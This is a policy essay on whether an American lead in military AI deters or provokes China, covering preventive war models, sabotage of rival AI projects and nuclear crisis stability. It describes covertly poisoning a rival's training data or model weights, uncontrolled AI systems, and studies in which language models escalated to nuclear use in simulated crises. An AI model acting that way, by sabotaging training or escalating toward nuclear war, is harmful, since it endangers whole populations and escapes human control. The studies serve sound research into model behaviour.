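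A lab that wanted to impress Beijing could go further without publishing its method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack is very easy to check, because anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys, but a subtle speed-up is much harder to verify. He was discussing results that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had published in July, when they affected no system in use. If the December attack takes little enough computation to run, outsiders could supply test keys and the lab could return the secrets, which would be a cleaner proof than most military uses of AI allow.

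Beijing did learn something about American AI more generally. Pruet and colleagues observe that different abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so a Chinese analyst might reasonably infer that models able to find new weaknesses in cryptography are also unusually good at other things. The inference is loose, and the analyst couldn't use it to estimate how many transports would sink in the Taiwan Strait. China may also worry about messages it has already sent, because new algorithms protect future messages but not old ones that the NSA has recorded.

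Beijing also cannot be sure that only the United States has the advantage. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a November 30 report in which university researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect information against future computers. The findings give Chinese leaders a reason to think that China might catch up, although they do not show that those models could match the December discovery.

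### Guessing too low and guessing too high

A rival that knows something is hidden has to guess how much. If it guesses too low, it may start a war it will probably lose, as in the example above. If it guesses too high, it may build up its own forces against a threat that does not exist, or even attack out of alarm.

After Sputnik in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States expanded its missile force. By 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States. Khrushchev's exaggeration gained him some prestige but helped leave his country further behind.

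The December disclosure produced a smaller case of overestimation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption, and a plunge in the price of Bitcoin. An American official felt obliged to say that bank accounts were not being drained and that nobody needed to hoard food. Military planners differ from investors, but they would also have to fill the gaps in a partial disclosure, and their work encourages them to consider the worst case.

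Secrecy can itself deter if the rival already believes that a capability exists. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, yet its neighbours plan on the assumption that it does. Israel keeps the details secret, but its neighbours have evidence from a known reactor and a former technician's photographs, and they know what a nuclear bomb would do.

AI gives a rival less evidence to judge by. Chinese leaders can be confident that American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, but not that any of those models would help stop an invasion. A cautious leader might wait because of that uncertainty. But the leader the United States most needs to deter, one already convinced of a quick victory, could just as easily ignore it.

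## Whether a growing AI lead invites attack

A rival that believes the United States has a lead in AI may decide that attacking is hopeless. But it may instead decide that attacking will soon be hopeless and that it should fight while it still can. If rivals reason the second way, the fifth premise of the argument for lab participation, that they respond to a lead by holding back, is false.

Strategists distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively to stop a future shift in power, even if the other side has no plans to attack. Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, with Egyptian divisions massing in Sinai, is the usual example of preemption. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor that was not yet operating was preventive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International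 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not. A growing AI lead mainly raises the risk of preventive attack, because it changes what a rival expects to face some years from now.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to break it. Even if its present leaders are sincere, their successors may want something else.

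In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. An America with far better AI might be able to make China give up its claim to Taiwan, or accept limits on its own AI, without fighting. Amodei's coalition similarly aims to bring autocracies to the point where they give up competing with democracies.

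### A two-period model

A small model shows when this fear is strong enough to cause a war. Suppose two states share something worth 1 today, and the whole future is worth w times as much. If the declining state fights now, it wins with chance p and keeps everything from then on. If it fights later, its chance is only p − D, so D is the size of the shift in power. War costs each side c. By attacking now, the declining state can expect

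p(1 + w) − c

To keep the peace, the rising state could hand over the whole of today's prize, worth 1. It will be less generous later, because by then it could fight and expect w(1 − p + D) − c, and it will not settle for less. That leaves at most w(p − D) + c for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + w(p − D) + c

Attacking is better than the best possible peace when

wD > 1 − p + 2c

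The left side is what the declining state loses when power shifts. On the right, 1 − p is the advantage of getting today's prize for certain instead of fighting for it, and 2c is what the two sides together lose by fighting.

With p = 0.5, w = 4 and c = 0.25, the threshold for D is 0.25. If the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to below 25%, no offer can stop it from attacking. If c is 1.5 instead, the threshold rises to 0.875, which D cannot reach because it cannot exceed p. When c is high enough, even the prospect of losing all chance of winning later does not make a preventive attack worthwhile.

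The declining state may also doubt that the shift will happen. If it thinks the chance is b, then bD replaces D.

| Case | Expected shift (bD) | Cost of war (c) | Attacking now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.85 | Peace is possible |
| Large shift | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.65 | Attack |
| Large shift, half believed | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.45 | Peace is possible |
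| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.90 | Peace is possible |

The model overstates the prospects for peace because it assumes the rising state concedes everything it can, which rising states seldom do. If the rising state gave up only half of today's prize, the threshold in the low-cost case would fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

It also reveals a tension in the case for a military lead. If AI is a main source of military power, as the first premise holds, D is large. If the lead lasts, as the third holds, the rival stands to lose more of its future. If the rival sees the lead and believes in it, as the fourth holds, b is close to 1. So the better those premises hold, the more reason a rival has to attack early. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about superintelligence. The United States might race to build it on the assumptions that it would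 give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but the same assumptions imply that a race makes great-power war more likely.

The fifth premise can still hold if c, the harm from war, is large enough. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and the harm from a nuclear war would far outweigh almost anything either could gain by fighting.

### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

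The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Pruet and colleagues point out that the lagging side has stronger reasons to attack if AI's benefits come suddenly rather than gradually. They add that a nation that believes it has time to respond is less likely to act rashly.

The model's result is similar. A drop of 0.4 in a single step is well past the low-cost threshold of 0.25. But if the drop comes in four steps of 0.1 and the rising state keeps making generous offers, the declining state always does better to wait for one more step. By the end it is too weak to attack, which is a stable outcome but a bleak one for the declining state.

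When militaries adopt AI slowly, the balance of power shifts more gradually, even if new models arrive abruptly. Slow adoption limits how much an AI lead can deter China, but also gives China less reason to panic.

Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations. The danger depends on which systems those abilities can affect. A model that finds flaws in hospital software barely changes the odds in a war, but one that might disable China's military command could change them suddenly. Beijing would have little time to find out which kind it was facing.

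### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on the rival's incentive to attack. They argue that no great power will let another build superintelligence alone, because the leading state could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

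They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
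5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider defence impractical. A data centre above ground cannot be protected from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could get in during construction. They would rather keep both sides vulnerable, as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did. They also want governments to make the ladder common knowledge, place data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

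If MAIM worked, neither side would try to dominate and nobody would have to attack. This is deterrence in the ordinary sense, but it deters countries from seeking an overwhelming lead, and Amodei wants democracies to seek one.

Three RAND researchers raised several objections to the proposal, and one of them repeats the main ones in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no clear point at which to attack, because a training run that will produce a decisive model may look much like the one before it, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable.

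These objections are strong against the claim that MAIM would prevent a race, but they give less reason to think attacks are unlikely. A worried government might try sabotage even if the threat of it had deterred nobody. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated. This result depends on the payoffs Root chose, and cooperation becomes possible in his model once he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

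Data centres are easy to hit. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, the day after the war with Iran began. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started. Damaging three buildings also falls far short of stopping a country's AI development, especially since a lab can keep copies of a model's weights in several places.

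### Why the probability looks low

The most direct study of the danger of preventive attack is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. It examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and concludes that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms.

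Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are much more worried about racing, but they also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. In the model, the first reason lowers b and the last raises c.

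Fearon, whose theory explains why shifts in power can cause wars, doubts that AGI would shift power enough to cause one. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let one side disarm a rival whose nuclear forces are properly deployed. No matter how good its AI, a country still could not safely invade a nuclear power or coerce it over something vital. If he is right, D is small when a state's survival is at stake.

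China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let Americans build AGI first, if they expect to make better use of it. Bombing the labs would then be self-defeating, because China would want to steal their work. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

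All of this could change if leaders' beliefs changed. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would become especially likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but undermine stability with China. The participants risked nothing, so the exercise is better evidence of which beliefs might matter to officials than of what a president would do.

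The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND research, notes that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to understand what powerful AI could do, but convincing them of its importance may make an attack more likely. Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Amodei's image of Marines facing medieval swordsmen goes against that advice, and if Chinese leaders take it seriously, it raises both b and D.

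### The leader as attacker

The fifth premise concerns what rivals do, but Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That makes the leading state the probable attacker. If the United States had AGI first and China were about to catch up, the United States would be in relative decline.

Before anyone has AGI, both sides are guessing about its effects, but the state that has it knows what it can do. That state also expects to win, and the model suggests it might be more tempted to attack because it would accept greater losses from war. Suppose the state's chance of victory is 90% now and will fall to 50% once the follower catches up. With w = 4, attacking is better than any peace if c is below 0.75. If the state's chance would instead fall from 50% to 10%, c has to be below 0.55.

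Some people in Washington already discuss striking China first to stop it from reaching AGI before the United States does. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urges the government to start preparing for extreme responses to Chinese progress, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. According to a South China Morning Post story quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes wants the Pentagon, the NSA and others to work out what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres. He calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports.

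This is one analyst's contingency planning and not American policy. But Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them a reason to think a United States with better AI would interfere with their programme.

### When states have bombed nuclear programmes, and when they have not

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that could quickly change the balance of power. Israel has attacked several rivals' programmes before they produced a bomb. In June 1981 eight of its F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and could do little to retaliate. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert and did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, which spared its government from having to respond.

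These attacks took little force and carried little risk for Israel, because each programme depended heavily on one building and neither country had nuclear weapons. The long-term effect of such attacks is less clear. After 1981 Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again eight months later.

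The superpowers did not attack in the cases that look more like today's rivalry. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some people proposed preventive strikes, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist. American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came. The United States also had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

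In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They sounded out Moscow about it in 1963 but got little interest, and China tested its first bomb the following year. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, Soviet officials hinted after fighting on the Chinese border that they might destroy its nuclear sites. They asked how Washington would react, but they did not attack either.

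States have bombed nuclear programmes only when the target could not hit back hard, and no nuclear power has started a preventive war against another. This supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. But the United States did not start a preventive war while it had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, which counts somewhat against their view that monopolists are more likely to attack.

The precedents are less reassuring because AI might shift the balance of power much further. China's first bombs did not threaten American superiority, since the United States already had thousands of warheads. If AI could do what Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect, a rival would fear a much greater loss than Washington did in 1964. Governments that fear such a loss might choose to attack early, as some German generals wanted to do in 1914, before Russia completed a large expansion of its army in 1917. Those generals,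 however, had no nuclear weapons to make them hesitate.

### Sabotage instead of war

A government that fears a rival's AI has less drastic options than open war. Mueller's list of targets includes chip factories, power lines, investors and researchers as well as data centres, and the methods he lists range from hacking to assassination.

Sabotage can be tempting even if it will probably fail. In the model's large shift, w = 4, D = 0.4 and the war cost is a ruinous 1.5. Preventing the shift is worth wD = 1.6 to the declining state, so a plot with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.32. If the other side responds to one plot in ten with war, the expected loss is about 0.19, and sabotage is still worthwhile. If it responds to one in five with war, the expected loss rises to 0.38, which is more than the plot is worth. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter sabotage, but only if the victim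 is likely to find out who did it. Mueller thinks a state that expects its attack to stay secret may be very hard to deter by threatening punishment.

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It slowed the programme for a while, and Iran did not go to war over it. A similar attack on a training run might delay a lab by a few months but would be unlikely to stop a country with several leading labs. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide also tend to achieve less.

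### A move on Taiwan

A move on Taiwan is a more dangerous alternative, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the strait turns into a war. Since American export controls already keep many of the best chips from China, a war that stopped production could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Mueller compares the choice facing a state that is losing the race to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. But the United States would keep the chips it had already installed, so its lead would shrink slowly, while China would suffer the harm of a war at once.

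China may also think it has a better chance of taking Taiwan by force now than it will have later. Fearon thinks AGI could help a country seize or defend limited territory even though it could not defeat a nuclear power outright, so D may be much larger in a war over Taiwan than in one over China's own survival. The drones the United States and Taiwan plan to buy will take years to arrive. If Chinese leaders believed these weapons would cut their chance of a successful landing from 50% to 20%, the shift of 0.3 would exceed the threshold in the low-cost example.

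A programme is most likely to invite attack when governments announce it early and deliver it late, because a rival then has both a reason to attack and time to do it. Replicator nearly fit this description, since it fell far short of its target, but China did not invade Taiwan while it was under way. China's leaders may have doubted the programme, expected an invasion to fail anyway or not wanted a war, so this is only mild evidence that rivals are less tempted to attack before delivery than the model implies.

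Governments can make these windows less dangerous by storing weapons on Taiwan before announcing large plans, or by adding them in small steps. But Taiwan has to pass its budgets in public, and American arms sales are public too.

### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends less on who is ahead. They borrow the idea from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means surviving it with enough forces left to respond, and apply it to the arrival of AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these appear. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

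Each part lowers a different incentive to attack. If American labs have spare data centres and protected copies of their models, a Chinese strike or act of sabotage is less likely to succeed. If American forces can cope with new Chinese weapons, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous to the United States, and an American president would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres to prevent it.

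Rideout does much less to reduce China's fear of an American lead. A data centre in Texas that can survive an attack doesn't make Beijing feel safer. China would need resilience of its own, or promises it could believe, before it could safely wait. By the same logic, the United States has some interest in Chinese AI being hard to destroy, though it would be difficult to persuade policymakers in Washington of this.

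Resilience also costs money and may slow the labs down. Keeping spare data centres idle or spreading chips over more sites would make it harder for a lab to stay ahead of its competitors. Mueller expects private companies to resist such sacrifices unless someone convinces them of the danger. A government that wanted both a long lead and a well-protected industry would probably have to pay for the protection itself.

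## Effects on nuclear deterrence and on crises

The main reason China is unlikely to attack the United States over a growing AI lead is that both countries have nuclear weapons. This deterrence lasts only while each side's weapons could survive an attack. An AI lead could help stop an invasion of Taiwan without affecting those weapons. But if it also let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, it could make war between them more likely.

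### Second-strike forces

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has suffered a nuclear attack. Its forces must survive the attack, receive an order and reach their targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how such forces became central to American policy as the country's early nuclear lead shrank. From the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit, so neither could expect to win. Later treaties limited weapons that threatened this balance, but New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

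Survivable forces also give leaders time. A government that might lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to launch them at the first sign of attack, and its rival then has a reason to strike even earlier. A government whose weapons are safe can wait to find out what has happened. This creates crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first.

AI superiority is mostly redundant for deterring a nuclear attack on American cities, since American submarines already do that. It could strengthen deterrence where nuclear threats are hard to believe, as in a limited war over Taiwan. Robert Work wanted conventional superiority alongside nuclear parity for this reason. But AI superiority would undermine nuclear deterrence if it put China's ability to retaliate in doubt. Beijing would have to plan for that possibility even if Washington had no intention of attacking.

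Disarming a rival is hard because an attacker would have to sink every submarine the rival has at sea. If the attacker has an independent chance q of finding and sinking each one, its chance of sinking all n is qⁿ.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all of 8 | Chance of sinking both of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 90% | 43% | 81% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

One surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack, because it may carry more than a dozen missiles with several warheads each. A country with few submarines at sea is much easier to disarm. China has fewer at sea than the United States, so American advances in detection would probably worry China more than Chinese advances would worry the United States. The formula also assumes that each hunt succeeds or fails independently, but a breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine at once.

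### Ten times faster than the submarine

OpenAI's example of undersea sensing concerns a breakthrough of that kind. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Suppose the last boats retire around 2080 and AI makes detection research ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would then have reached a level that planners would otherwise have expected in 2130, some fifty years after the last boats retire.

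Pruet and colleagues cite real research behind the example. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and engineers are using AI to separate these disturbances from noise and combine readings from different kinds of sensor. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive but need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Generative AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

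The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a sensor a thousand times as sensitive. Such a sensor also picks up more noise from waves, rocks and solar storms. If each sensor could detect a submarine 10 km away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, and watching 50 million square kilometres of ocean (less than a third of the Pacific) would take roughly 160,000 sensors. Following submarines as they leave port or pass through narrow waters would be much easier, which gives China another reason to worry because its submarines have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific.

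An attacker would then have to track every submarine and sink them all at nearly the same time. The defender could respond with decoys, quieter machinery, patrols in better protected waters or attacks on the sensors, and AI could help it develop these too. Even with faster science, the attacker would still have to build and install the sensors, and would face the same slow adoption as any other armed force. A sudden loss of the American submarine force therefore looks unlikely in the next decade. But a country can become nervous long before its rival could disarm it.

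### Mobile missiles, warning satellites and command

Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which he thinks might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that none of this may be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to assume so. If a large AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have the same reason to fear a lead held by Amodei's coalition, which complicates his strategy.

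Countries also carry missiles on trucks to make them harder to find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, long-range missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that nuclear powers might move towards hair-trigger alert in response. AI could certainly help analysts search satellite images for launchers, but destroying a launcher is harder because it can move while the attacker's missile is in flight. If a truck drives at 40 km an hour during a 30-minute flight, it could end up anywhere within 20 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys trucks within 4 km, covering that area would take about 25 warheads.

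Roads and terrain would narrow the search for mobile launchers, and a missile that received new directions in flight could be much more effective. The defender can use tunnels, dummy launchers, camouflage and jamming. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, so that example is only modestly reassuring.

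Cyberattacks on warning and command systems would threaten many weapons at once. They could leave submarines intact but without orders, or blind a government to an incoming strike. Keeping these systems off the internet helps but does not guarantee safety, as *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes, citing Stuxnet. However, an attacker could not fully test its method beforehand and would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities if the software failed. Governments can keep separate communication channels and use AI to search their own networks for flaws. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to its wider AI-supported command network, which could speed up communication but might give hackers more ways in.

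A state may be tempted to use a cyber weapon even when it is unsure the weapon will work. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which military officers, officials and academics played through a crisis. Many of the groups that could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

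### How deterrence could fail

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers affiliated with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, take the danger of a scientific breakthrough seriously. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that the United States cannot preserve its security with the weapons it now plans to buy. Pruet later co-wrote the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent.

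Generous and colleagues draw their evidence from fields where AI has already proved forecasts wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold soon achieved. These cases show that planners can be wrong by decades, but protein researchers had a large public database, and hardly anyone has comparable recordings of missile submarines. Generous and colleagues also count identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. That seems doubtful, since a convincing test needs a real submarine at sea.

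Generous and colleagues think deterrence could fail in four ways, one of which is a breakthrough that stops the United States from responding to an attack. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, so the armed forces might be unable to repair a weakness in time. They would rather prepare many different kinds of retaliation, including options that the United States has developed but never deployed. A rival would then have to defeat all of them. Generous and colleagues admit that this could start an arms race, and Beijing would find it hard to tell a weapon meant for retaliation from one meant for a first strike.

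Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. AI might help someone design a cyber or biological weapon that investigators could not trace, or spread large amounts of false evidence during a crisis. Amodei raises the possibility that someone could use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Deterrence by punishment is weak against such attacks, and improving defences would probably help more than building better missiles.

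Escalation could also become less predictable. Generous and colleagues ask how China or the United States would react to an attack on its AI data centres, and whether governments would fight more readily if machines took most of the losses. Nobody has established where the red lines are. They also worry about an AI system outside anyone's control, which might not respond to threats at all. A lead in military AI would not deter such a system, and might even have helped to create it.

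### Warning systems and machines that launch

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet system wrongly reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on. People who have learned to trust an AI system might be less willing to overrule it, a tendency known as automation bias.

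Better warning software could reduce false alarms, but it would also make each one harder to dismiss. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks.

| Chance of a false alarm per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

An officer who doubts an alarm from the first system will usually be right. The second system produces a hundred times fewer false alarms, which is a large gain in safety, but a leader is far more likely to act on the ones that occur. The gain is most secure if the leader's weapons can survive an attack, because then even a convincing alarm does not require an immediate launch.

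Some governments have tried to make retaliation less dependent on a leader's survival. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, used no modern AI. It monitored Soviet soil for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A country that feared that American AI could disable its command system might want a similar system.

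Automation may also make threats more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 members of the public in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Respondents rated the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated.

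The 117 members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain when the threat was so strange.

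Subjects in the experiment were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the machine was on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because software is hard to display. The subjects also faced no consequences for their answers, and the experiment covered only one crisis. Still, the automated threat protected an invader in this scenario, so automation could help an aggressor keep stronger conventional forces away. That would reduce the value of an AI lead in conventional war.

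*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Those promises still allow AI to shape the warnings and options that leaders receive.

### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models reason about such choices by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options,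 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally changed a nuclear-level choice to a more extreme one.

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. Payne attributes the other two cases to simulated accidents that worsened GPT-5.2's already extreme choices, although some of his footnotes describe those two cases as deliberate. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

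Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won 75% of the games with one, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. A safety test without time pressure would have given a misleading picture of both models.

The rules explain part of this aggression. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so restraint tended to lose. Gemini made its deliberate choice of all-out war in a scenario where the players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. The models also had no families or cities to lose. Finally, 21 games are too few to estimate how often a model would behave in a given way.

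Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with no territory to win, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but no model used nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of answers. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

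Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead lowered it to 37%.

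These simulations are therefore poor predictions of what states would do. American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 feared for their own lives and countries, and they made concessions that Payne's models never tried. The results are more useful as a warning about relying on models for advice. A staff officer who asks a model for options under a deadline could get a more aggressive list than the same model would give without the deadline, and might not notice. Before using a model this way, a military should test it repeatedly, with different deadlines, wordings and countries, and compare its answers with those of experienced officers.

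### When better intelligence calms a crisis

Some scholars expect AI to make crises safer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve early warning and help inspectors verify arms control agreements, as long as people keep control of nuclear weapons. Faster staff work could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 of them to check the warning and prepare options, using AI to cut that work to three minutes would give the leader 12 more minutes to think. The benefit disappears if commanders respond by demanding a faster decision.

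In 1962, American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were all ready, which gave President Kennedy and his advisers almost a week to debate before announcing a blockade. An AI system that detected the preparations earlier might have given them longer. Such systems could also show a worried government that its rival's bombers are still in their hangars and its rival's troops are not moving.

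Pruet and colleagues warn that a government that understands too little may attack out of fear, while one that understands a great deal may become confident that it can win. The effect depends largely on what the intelligence is about. Evidence that a rival is not preparing to attack should calm a crisis, but knowing exactly where its missiles are makes a first strike more tempting. The same satellites and models can provide both kinds of information, and the rival cannot easily tell which kind its opponent is looking for.

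## Why deterrence also requires believable restraint

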